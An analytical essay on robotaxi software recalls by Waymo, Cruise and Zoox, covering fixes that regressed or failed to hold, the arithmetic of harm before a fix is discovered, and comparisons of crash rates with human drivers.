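In the December request, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and the confidential totals, the agency can calculate the rate of failures per encounter before and after each software version, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do so yet.

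Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The absence of citations, if accurately reported, would be quite strong evidence. There were probably about 20 weeks of school between March and early November, and Austin's cameras run automatically. If citations averaged even one a week, the chance of seeing none in 20 weeks would be about one in 500 million. But a citation requires somebody to notice the event and act on it, and the first event in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to one. Waymo also hasn't said how much of the improvement came from better software and how much, if any, came from keeping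 cars away from buses.

NHTSA's majority figure and Waymo's account of a clean spring can both be true. If they are, the violations continued through the winter, and a later change, not the recall remedy, stopped most of them. The loop would have worked, but only after more than one attempt, and children at bus stops would have been exposed to the violations in the meantime.

### Freeway construction zones

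Waymo went through a similar sequence with construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. In each, a car in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put in place "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of freeway closures.

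On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active construction. This was a different mistake, because knowing about planned closures helps a car choose its route, but these cars were already on the freeway with the cones in front of them. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

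Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on a recall on June 8. It began updating the cars on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25, and the last car had the new software by June 29. The main software changes in the remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one.

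Improving recognition repaired the software without changing what it was supposed to do. The change in priorities was a retrospective requirement, like the one for school buses. Slowing down when in doubt was also a new requirement, and probably the most useful one, because it applies before the software has confirmed a construction zone. Engineers still have to choose how likely a construction zone must be before the car slows. If the threshold is 5%, the car will often slow on an open freeway with fast traffic behind it. If the threshold is 80%, the car may reach the workers before it slows.

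The remedy also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. After January 12, this seems to have risks as well as benefits, though the assistant's question is easier to answer when excavators are in view.

The June remedy held until autumn at best. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three presumably involved the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

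California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. The spokesperson added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its correction works.

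In June, Waymo itself decided when the fix was good enough to return to freeways, but in California it now has to convince someone else.

Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too, and on November 19 it filed two more recalls. Each covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy was to stay off freeways while Waymo worked on a fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and said there had been no injuries or collisions.

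The second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car was obeying a police officer directing traffic when something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 6. The missing requirement seems to have been that the car remember an instruction after losing sight of the officer. A human driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Software that only checks whether a hand signal is visible may let the car go when the officer disappears from view, unless engineers specify how long an instruction lasts.

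### One problem or several

Waymo's November recall, which covers the autumn events in closed lanes, has its own number and list of events. Formally, the June recall has a finished remedy and the November recall describes a new defect, but the DMV treated the same events as a recurrence. Which view is right depends on the cause, which Waymo has not published in detail. If the cars again chose a closed lane over some other hazard, the June requirement failed. If they met a layout of cones or barriers that the software had never learned, the requirement was sound but the software failed to recognize the closure. A later release might also have undone part of the June fix. Waymo's autumn count starts on October 1, some 14 weeks after the cars began returning to freeways. A long quiet period followed by eight events would fit either that explanation or a change in where roadworks took place.

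Counts of successful fixes can be misleading, because a company that defines each defect narrowly will have a long list of fixes that held.

The events were also clustered in time, like the dark traffic lights in the San Francisco power cut. Of the 24 events listed in Waymo's two freeway recalls, 15 happened on three days, so the engineers had fewer than 24 separate lessons to learn.

The bunching also suggests a requirement separate from recognising cones. When one car enters a closed lane, the company could keep every other car off that stretch of road until a person has checked it. If a person could do this within a few minutes, one or two cars might have been involved on May 18 instead of seven, and the company would still have learned from the failure.

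### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The defect was that on faster roads a car might slow for such water but not stop.

This time the software had recognised the danger correctly, so adding more images of floods would have made little sense. It lacked a firm enough rule about what to do next, and slowing down is the wrong response to water that can carry the car away. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, and might be reasonable for a doubtful patch of water on a fast road, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

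Waymo narrowed the ODD within hours instead of trying to write that rule the same day. It used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The company decided on a recall four days later and filed the report, covering 3,791 vehicles, on May 6. It described the new limits as an interim remedy and was still developing the final one.

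An engineer can easily check the interim requirement by comparing the cars' positions with the list of closed roads. But the requirement depends on predicting where the water will be. A burst water main in dry weather would flood a road that no weather restriction had closed, and a car that arrived there would still have the old software. How long such a limit stays in place also depends on how long the company is willing to lose passengers because of closed roads.

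Limits on where the cars can drive have, while in force, held better than the software remedies. While Waymo kept its cars off freeways, they couldn't enter freeway construction zones. This result is trivial in one sense, but excluding such situations is the purpose of an operational design domain (ODD).

### Known rules in the wrong order

The three defects involved a school bus, roadworks and deep water, none of which is an exotic situation. Two of the three remedies reordered priorities that Waymo's engineers already knew about. One put staying stopped for a school bus ahead of clearing the way, and the other put keeping out of construction zones ahead of avoiding other freeway hazards.

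If engineers had checked their rules against each other in pairs before launch, they would probably have found the school bus conflict. They may not have thought it worth resolving, though, because the old predictions hardly ever indicated that a car was blocking the bus it had stopped for.

The way engineers write the order down affects whether a fix lasts. Planning software often compares options by giving each a cost. Suppose that moving past a loading bus costs 50 points, and blocking a priority vehicle costs 80 points multiplied by the probability p that the car is really blocking one. The car stays where it is if

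80p < 50

With p = 0.6, the penalty for blocking is 48, and the car waits. If a new release raises the estimate to 0.65, the penalty becomes 52, and the car drives on and violates the school bus rule, even though nobody has changed that rule. These figures are all invented, and Waymo has not published how its software makes this choice.

An engineer could raise the cost of passing the bus from 50 to 70. That would end the failures and pass every test in the suite, but it would last only until a later release produced a p above 0.875. Raising the cost above 80, or forbidding the car to move while the stop arm is out, would look the same on the day of the release but would hold however the predictions changed.

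A strict order can itself cause a collision if it never allows a driver to swerve between cones to avoid a lorry that has stopped dead. Waymo said its freeway remedy would make the software "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones, which suggests that it kept some balance between the two hazards. That may be the right choice on a freeway, but the next release could upset a balance more easily than a strict order.

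This evidence does not give a reliable figure for how often fixes work. The defects became public because they were serious enough for a recall, and what happened after the fixes became public because something went wrong again. Successful fixes mostly leave no public record. The three cases support a narrower conclusion, that writing the right requirement did not guarantee the car would behave correctly, because it still had to recognise when the requirement applied.

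### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Whether a fix to a driver-assistance system holds also depends on the driver. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. An over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

NHTSA opened a recall query the following April, prompted by crashes in cars that already had the update and by its own tests of updated cars. By May 2024 it had identified 20 such crashes. The agency pointed out that part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and that a driver could easily reverse it.

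Tesla could therefore update every car and still have drivers who left part of the remedy off. Even with everything switched on, drivers had to pay attention, which the software can encourage but can't control. The 20 crashes, like NHTSA's majority of school bus incidents, are flawed evidence because they are counted without the distance driven. Nobody can say whether crashes became rarer without knowing how far updated cars drove with Autopilot on.

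### Why a better network loses old abilities

Waymo's August release was meant to be an improvement, and on most roads it may have been one. Researchers in machine learning call a single case of this kind a "negative flip": an example that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The two rates determine the change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

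In the earlier example of 10,000 scenarios, the new version gained 40 and lost 12. Its accuracy rose by 0.28 percentage points, and its negative flip rate was 0.12%. An engineer who looked only at accuracy could not tell whether the new version had gained 28 and lost none or gained 1,028 and lost 1,000.

The losses can be surprisingly large. Suppose the old version fails 2% of the scenarios and the new one fails only 1%. If the two versions make unrelated mistakes, the negative flip rate is

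0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98%

The new version fails 100 scenarios, half as many as the old version, but the old version handled 98 of those 100. Real versions share many mistakes because some scenes are hard for any network, so the actual number of new failures should lie somewhere between zero and 98.

The cause is that the same weights in a network contribute to many behaviours at once. Ordinary software might keep its rule for school buses in one place, where a change to the cut-in predictor wouldn't affect it. Training a network adjusts the shared weights to lower the average loss, which can fall even as a few rare cases get worse. Many different settings of the weights also give almost the same average loss, so even two networks trained on identical data can make different mistakes if they start from different random weights.

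The effect is strongest when engineers train only on the new examples, because nothing in the training then preserves the network's old abilities. Researchers call the result "catastrophic forgetting". The simplest protection is to mix old examples with the new ones, as Xiaomi's engineers did in *DriveFoundry*.

A more targeted method compares the new network with the old one during training. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed "focal distillation", which penalises the new network for departing from the old one's output and gives more weight to examples that the old one got right. In outline, the quantity that training reduces is

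loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ w_i × (difference between old and new outputs on example i)

Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weight w_i is α + β if the old network was right about example i, and α if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from the old network's answer is six times as large when that answer was right. Yan and colleagues also found that using several networks together as the reference reduced negative flips further. Every such penalty ties the new network to the old one, which leaves it less freedom to improve.

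More recent work suggests that the type of training matters too. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task: imitating given answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and receives rewards. When both models had learned the new task about equally well, the one trained with rewards had forgotten less. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original ones. The experiments used language models and a robot model, not cars. If the result carries over to driving, a company that corrects its network with rewards in simulation should cause fewer regressions than one that trains it to copy 20,000 new clips.

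These methods reduce negative flips in a single network, but the school bus regression may not have been such a flip. The new predictions could have been more accurate on every prediction test, and the car could still have driven past the bus because of how another part of the software used them. Engineers can catch this kind of regression only by testing the whole system in closed-loop simulation.

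They also need enough school bus encounters in the suite. If a new version drives off in 1% of its encounters with loading buses, 50 simulated encounters have about a 60% chance of missing the fault, and 300 have about a 5% chance. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. If a car met a loading bus once every 5,000 miles, as in the earlier invented example, the fleet would have recorded 300 encounters in less than a week of school.

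## How much harm comes before the fix

Even a lasting fix comes too late for anyone the car has already hurt. Critics say that companies write requirements only after each crash, and some people who are fairly relaxed about robotaxis describe the process similarly. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Hogan thinks companies will have to solve a million more questions like this "as they come", much as people do when they learn to drive. How bad that is depends on how many of these encounters hurt somebody and whether the company notices the ones that don't.

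### Harm per discovery

Suppose a fraction h of the events of one kind cause harm, and the company notices each event with probability d, whether or not it was harmful. On average, 1/d events occur up to and including the first one the company notices. The expected number of harmful events among them is

harms before discovery = h/d

If one event in 100 causes harm and the company notices half of all events, there are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 harms per discovery, so the company discovers 50 kinds of failure for each person harmed. If it notices only the harmful events, d equals h and the result is 1, which means one person is harmed for each kind of failure discovered and the critics' charge is literally true.

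Most companies are somewhere in between, because they hear about nearly every injury and about some of the harmless events. If a company notices every harmful event and a share m of the harmless ones, the expected number of harms is

h / (h + (1 − h)m)

| Share of harmless events noticed (m) | Harms if 1% of events are harmful | Harms if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
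| 10% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

When a failure rarely hurts anyone, a company that notices only one harmless event in 100 still halves the harm. Even perfect monitoring can at most halve the harm from a failure that hurts somebody half the time, so engineers have to find such problems before launch.

The fleet also keeps driving between the discovery and the fix. If n more events occur in that time, the expected number of harms rises by hn. In August 2025 a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of the oncoming lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox had identified 62 unnecessary lane crossings near intersections by December 5. It released a partial fix in November and the rest on December 19.

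None of the 62 crossings led to a collision, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such crossings would. But if the true rate is 1%, the expected number of collisions from 62 crossings is 0.6, about thirty times the 0.02 in the first example. Once a company's monitoring is good, slow fixes can account for most of the harm.

### Sixteen recalls

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed at least 16 recalls of automated driving software with NHTSA between April 2023 and November 2026. Ranges of days in the table run from the first release of the fix to its completion. The last column is a judgement based on what American driver's handbooks usually contain.

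| Filed | Failure | What prompted the fix | Days from first known event to fix | In a driver's handbook? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | Cruise: misjudged an articulated bus | Collision | 2 | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | Cruise: pulled over with a pedestrian under the car | Serious injury | Up to 31, test cars only | Yes |
| Feb 2024 | Waymo: misjudged a pickup towed backwards | Two collisions | 9–32 | In general terms |
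| Jun 2024 | Waymo: hit a utility pole | Damage to the car | 8–16 | Too obvious to mention |
| Aug 2024 | Cruise: braked hard with someone close behind | Collisions and an NHTSA investigation | More than 500 | In general terms |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox: braked hard near motorcycles | Injuries | 97–197 | In general terms |
| May 2025 | Zoox: misjudged a car creeping out of a driveway | Collision | 8–9 | Yes |
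| May 2025 | Waymo: hit gates and chains | Collisions | 704–753 | Too obvious to mention |
| May 2025 | Zoox: moved off beside a fallen scooter rider | Minor injury | 13 | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo: passed loading school buses | Monitoring and citations | 44–56 | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox: crossed lane lines at intersections | Near miss | 73–115 | Yes |
| May 2026 | Waymo: drove into floodwater | Empty car in the water | 0 for operating limits, software pending at filing | Yes |
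| Jul 2026 | Waymo: entered freeway construction zones | Near misses | 66–79 | Yes |
| Jul 2026 | Zoox: drove into a smoky fire scene | Near miss | 25 | Yes |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo: entered closed freeway lanes | Near misses | No final fix by November 30 | Yes |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo: lost sight of an officer directing traffic | Collision | First date not public | Yes |

Ten of the 16 recalls followed a collision, and three of those collisions involved injuries. The charge that fixes follow crashes is therefore mostly right for this list, though most of the fixes did not follow injuries. All nine recalls up to May 2025 followed a collision, compared with only one of the seven since. The companies' monitoring might have improved. They might also have used to fix harmless failures without filing anything, and now file more often because NHTSA expects it.

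The median time to a finished fix was 32 days across the 13 recalls whose filings allow a figure. Companies moved fastest after a single alarming event. When a Zoox car in Las Vegas hit a car that had crept out of a driveway and stopped, Zoox paused its whole driverless fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox established within two days that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, so it resumed driving on slower roads while it repaired the software. The fix took nine days, so the pause and the restriction to slower roads protected people sooner.

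Waymo took about two years to fix the way its cars handled gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with such barriers from December 2022, none of which hurt anyone. Waymo had identified the problem before NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, so poor monitoring doesn't explain the delay. Hitting a chain across a driveway at low speed does little harm, but a collision with a gate would have been much more serious if a cyclist had been hidden behind it.

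A fleet can also repeat a mistake before anyone has time to learn from it. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software could not have been retrained in those few minutes, but a warning to nearby cars might have prevented the second collision.

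### Rules that existed already

The handbook column makes the charge look worse in one respect, because in 11 of the 16 cases a learner driver would have read the relevant rule before taking a test. From these events, the companies usually learned a way their software could break the rule.

The utility pole collision is typical. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for it. The pole stood inside the road boundary with no hard edge around it on the map, the software gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. The documents already settled that the car should not hit a pole, so the fix was a repair, as it was for the red light against a low sun.

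The fix for the articulated bus was also a repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise says that the rear half of the bus hid the front half, and that the software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow. A release on January 12, ten weeks before the collision, had introduced the fault. The school bus failures also began with a release, so updates introduced at least two of the 16 faults.

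A Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records this as the only such event Zoox had experienced. Driver handbooks include the rule to slow down when you can't see, but a network has to learn how smoke appears in its sensor data before it can apply that rule.

### Fixes that leave no record

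The table can't show how much harm typically comes before a fix, because it includes only fixes that led to a recall. In an invented example, a company fixes 500 failures in a year after harmless events and five after collisions. If it files recalls for the five collisions and for five of the others, half of its recalls follow a collision, although only 1% of its fixes do. The table also omits failures that nobody has noticed, so the true number of harms per discovery could be much lower than the table suggests, or somewhat higher.

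The table's contents also depend on negotiation. Zoox told NHTSA that its vehicles' hard braking was neither a defect nor an unreasonable risk, but filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", months after updating the software. Cruise filed its hard-braking recall because NHTSA asked for one to close an investigation. If NHTSA had been less persistent, both rows would be missing and the companies' records would look better.

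To estimate h and d, outsiders would need a list of all safety fixes, with the date of the first known event for each fix and whether that event hurt anyone.

### The death in Tempe

Uber was still testing its automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat, when one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the night of March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

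According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these categories several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and had to predict her path without it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

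About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The operator was looking at a phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, instead of delaying, it would have slowed to about 15 mph by the time it reached her, 23 metres away. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to prevent it and Uber's own system from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

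This was a retrospective requirement in the strict sense, because Uber's design had no provision for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. It was also among the easiest requirements to think of, since people do this every day. Uber's test cars had presumably met many of them, and in most of those encounters nobody was hurt because the pedestrian was far enough away or the operator braked. In the model's terms, h was small and there were plenty of harmless events to learn from. Uber could have found the gap by checking why its software kept failing to recognise these people as pedestrians.

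The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when its category changed. Uber then ran the revised software on the recording. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A design review could have led to both changes before the crash.

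### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard, but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, according to Quartz.

After a collision, Cruise's software could either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. Pulling over is often right, and California's driver handbook tells drivers to move out of traffic after a collision if nobody is hurt. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

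Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the remedy mainly by its result: the updated car would have remained stationary on October 2. That outcome could be stored as a test, but it does not provide a rule for other crashes. A broader rule would forbid a car that may have touched a person from moving again until someone has established where that person is. It would not depend on the software classifying the impact correctly, though the car would sometimes block a lane after hitting a rubbish bin.

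Nineteen months later, a rider on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then began to move but didn't touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the first impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) gives a different technical cause: at very low speeds, the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. The broader requirement would have covered both cars, but an engineer at Zoox who had read Cruise's recall as a problem with classifying side impacts would have found nothing to fix.

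Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its engineers took about three weeks to work this out from old driving data and many simulations. The driverless fleet kept running until October 26, 24 days after the crash. If it drove a million miles in that time (an assumed figure), the chance of a repeat was about 1% to 10%. At the rate Cruise estimated, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would average one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

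A car that pulls over with somebody underneath will nearly always injure them, so monitoring could not have done much about this failure, and Cruise had to find it before launch. Cruise later showed that it could find comparable circumstances in simulation, which suggests that engineers could have found the failure earlier if they had asked what happens when the person is under the car.

Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and paused production of its purpose-built robotaxi after California suspended its licence. NHTSA later fined the company for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, which made it harder for outsiders to see which requirement was missing. Cruise's driverless service never resumed, and its owner, GM, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

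The recall was also narrower than the investigation it closed. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume*, the agency had been asking whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall changed only what 950 driving systems would do after a collision (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). This might have left a serious gap in pedestrian safety if the cars had gone back into service.

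### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo said the child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

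If these figures are right, the car reacted very well. At 14 mph it would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy as at 6 mph. But the comparison assumes that a human driver would also have been going 17 mph when the child appeared. A careful driver who saw parked cars, children and a crossing guard outside a school might already have slowed down.

A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. For a given braking force and distance, the drop in the square of the speed is fixed:

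17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

A car that began braking at the same point at just under 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child, assuming the child took the same path. The relevant requirement may be about how fast to approach a school at drop-off time, which a test of how quickly the car brakes wouldn't show.

NHTSA opened an investigation that month into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school and the time of day, and the NTSB began its own. Claims Journal mentioned both in late November 2026 without reporting an outcome, and no recall in the table arose from this collision. Without an outcome, the event is hard to classify. If the speed was reasonable, the car did what it should have done and the collision adds no new requirement, but if it wasn't, this was another requirement that came after an injury.

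### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These are individual cases, and Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company says they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports.

Waymo divides its crashes by its miles and compares this rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, which it builds mainly from police records. People leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a robotaxi company must report nearly all of its own, so researchers have to add an estimate of the missing human crashes to the benchmark. They also have to give more weight to busy central streets, where robotaxis spend a larger share of their time than most drivers do.

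The estimated benefit depends on which crashes researchers count. IIHS's figure of 68% covers crashes that people would typically report to the police. The insurer Swiss Re, in a study with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The 95% figure covers only serious crashes. The reductions are larger for more serious crashes, plausibly because many minor crashes happen when someone drives into the back of a stopped robotaxi, which its software can do little to prevent.

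Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to matter. In a hypothetical example, the benchmark predicts 40 serious crashes and the fleet has two. The estimated reduction is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be a very large improvement on human drivers.

IIHS is the most independent check, since US insurers fund it and would lose money by underestimating crashes. Swiss Re's claims data are useful because they don't depend on what Waymo chooses to report as a crash. But outsiders still rely on Waymo for mileage figures.

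Much less is known about deaths. At the 2013 rate for American drivers, about two deaths would be expected in 200 million miles. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another driver then hit the rider. Neither death points to a fault in Waymo's software, but two events are far too few to establish a rate. The comparison is also awkward because the national death rate counts a two-vehicle crash once, while a tally by vehicle involved counts it against each vehicle.

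### What produced the low average

A low crash rate doesn't show that learning from the fleet caused it. Waymo's cars have no human driver who could be drunk, texting or asleep, they have sensors on all sides, and for years they stayed off freeways. All of this would reduce crashes even if engineers never fixed anything after launch.

Waymo's results give some reason to doubt that post-launch fixes have been removing a large share of injury crashes. Its researchers reported about 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, the figure was still about 80%. If the fixes had been having that effect, the gap should have widened.

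However, there are good explanations that favour the loop. The fleet moved into new cities, where fixes may have kept its record from getting worse. Other drivers may also cause most of the remaining injury crashes, which would have left little for fixes to remove. Waymo could settle much of this by running old and new software through the same large set of simulated conflicts and publishing how many injuries each version would have caused.

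The recall table is just as poor a guide to total harm. A fleet with 16 known failures, each occurring once every 10 million miles and causing an injury 1% of the time, would injure 0.016 people per million miles. A fleet with a single known failure that occurs once every million miles and causes an injury half the time would injure 0.5. A company that searches hard for failures and readily files recalls can therefore have a longer list and safer cars. The table also can't be used to compare automated cars with human drivers, who have no recall list.

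### Whether a good average excuses a known gap

Companies have cited fleet averages to NHTSA in their defence. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), Cruise presented data in February 2024 showing that unexpected braking was much less common in its cars than among human drivers, but NHTSA still asked for a recall. Waymo likewise spent months discussing comparative risk with the agency before filing its recall over gates and chains.

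NHTSA's position makes sense when a company can fix a failure without giving up the safety benefit. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain number of miles, and robotaxis would injure five, one of them because of a failure that engineers could have foreseen (invented figures). Fixing that failure would reduce the robotaxis' injuries to four without giving up any of the 95 they already prevent.

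The answer changes if the fix delays the service. If those miles are one year's driving, and the whole fleet waits three weeks for engineers to finish a review, the delay gives up about 5.5 of the 95 prevented injuries, while the review prevents one in the first year. The review would then take five or six years to prevent as many injuries as the delay allowed, assuming that people would make the same trips with human drivers during the delay. A company that faced this choice would have a serious argument for launching before the review was finished.

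In the cases above, engineers could have checked what a car does with a person underneath it, or whether the design allows for people crossing between crosswalks, while test cars were already on the road with operators inside. Uber and Cruise would not have needed to hold back a service to make these checks.
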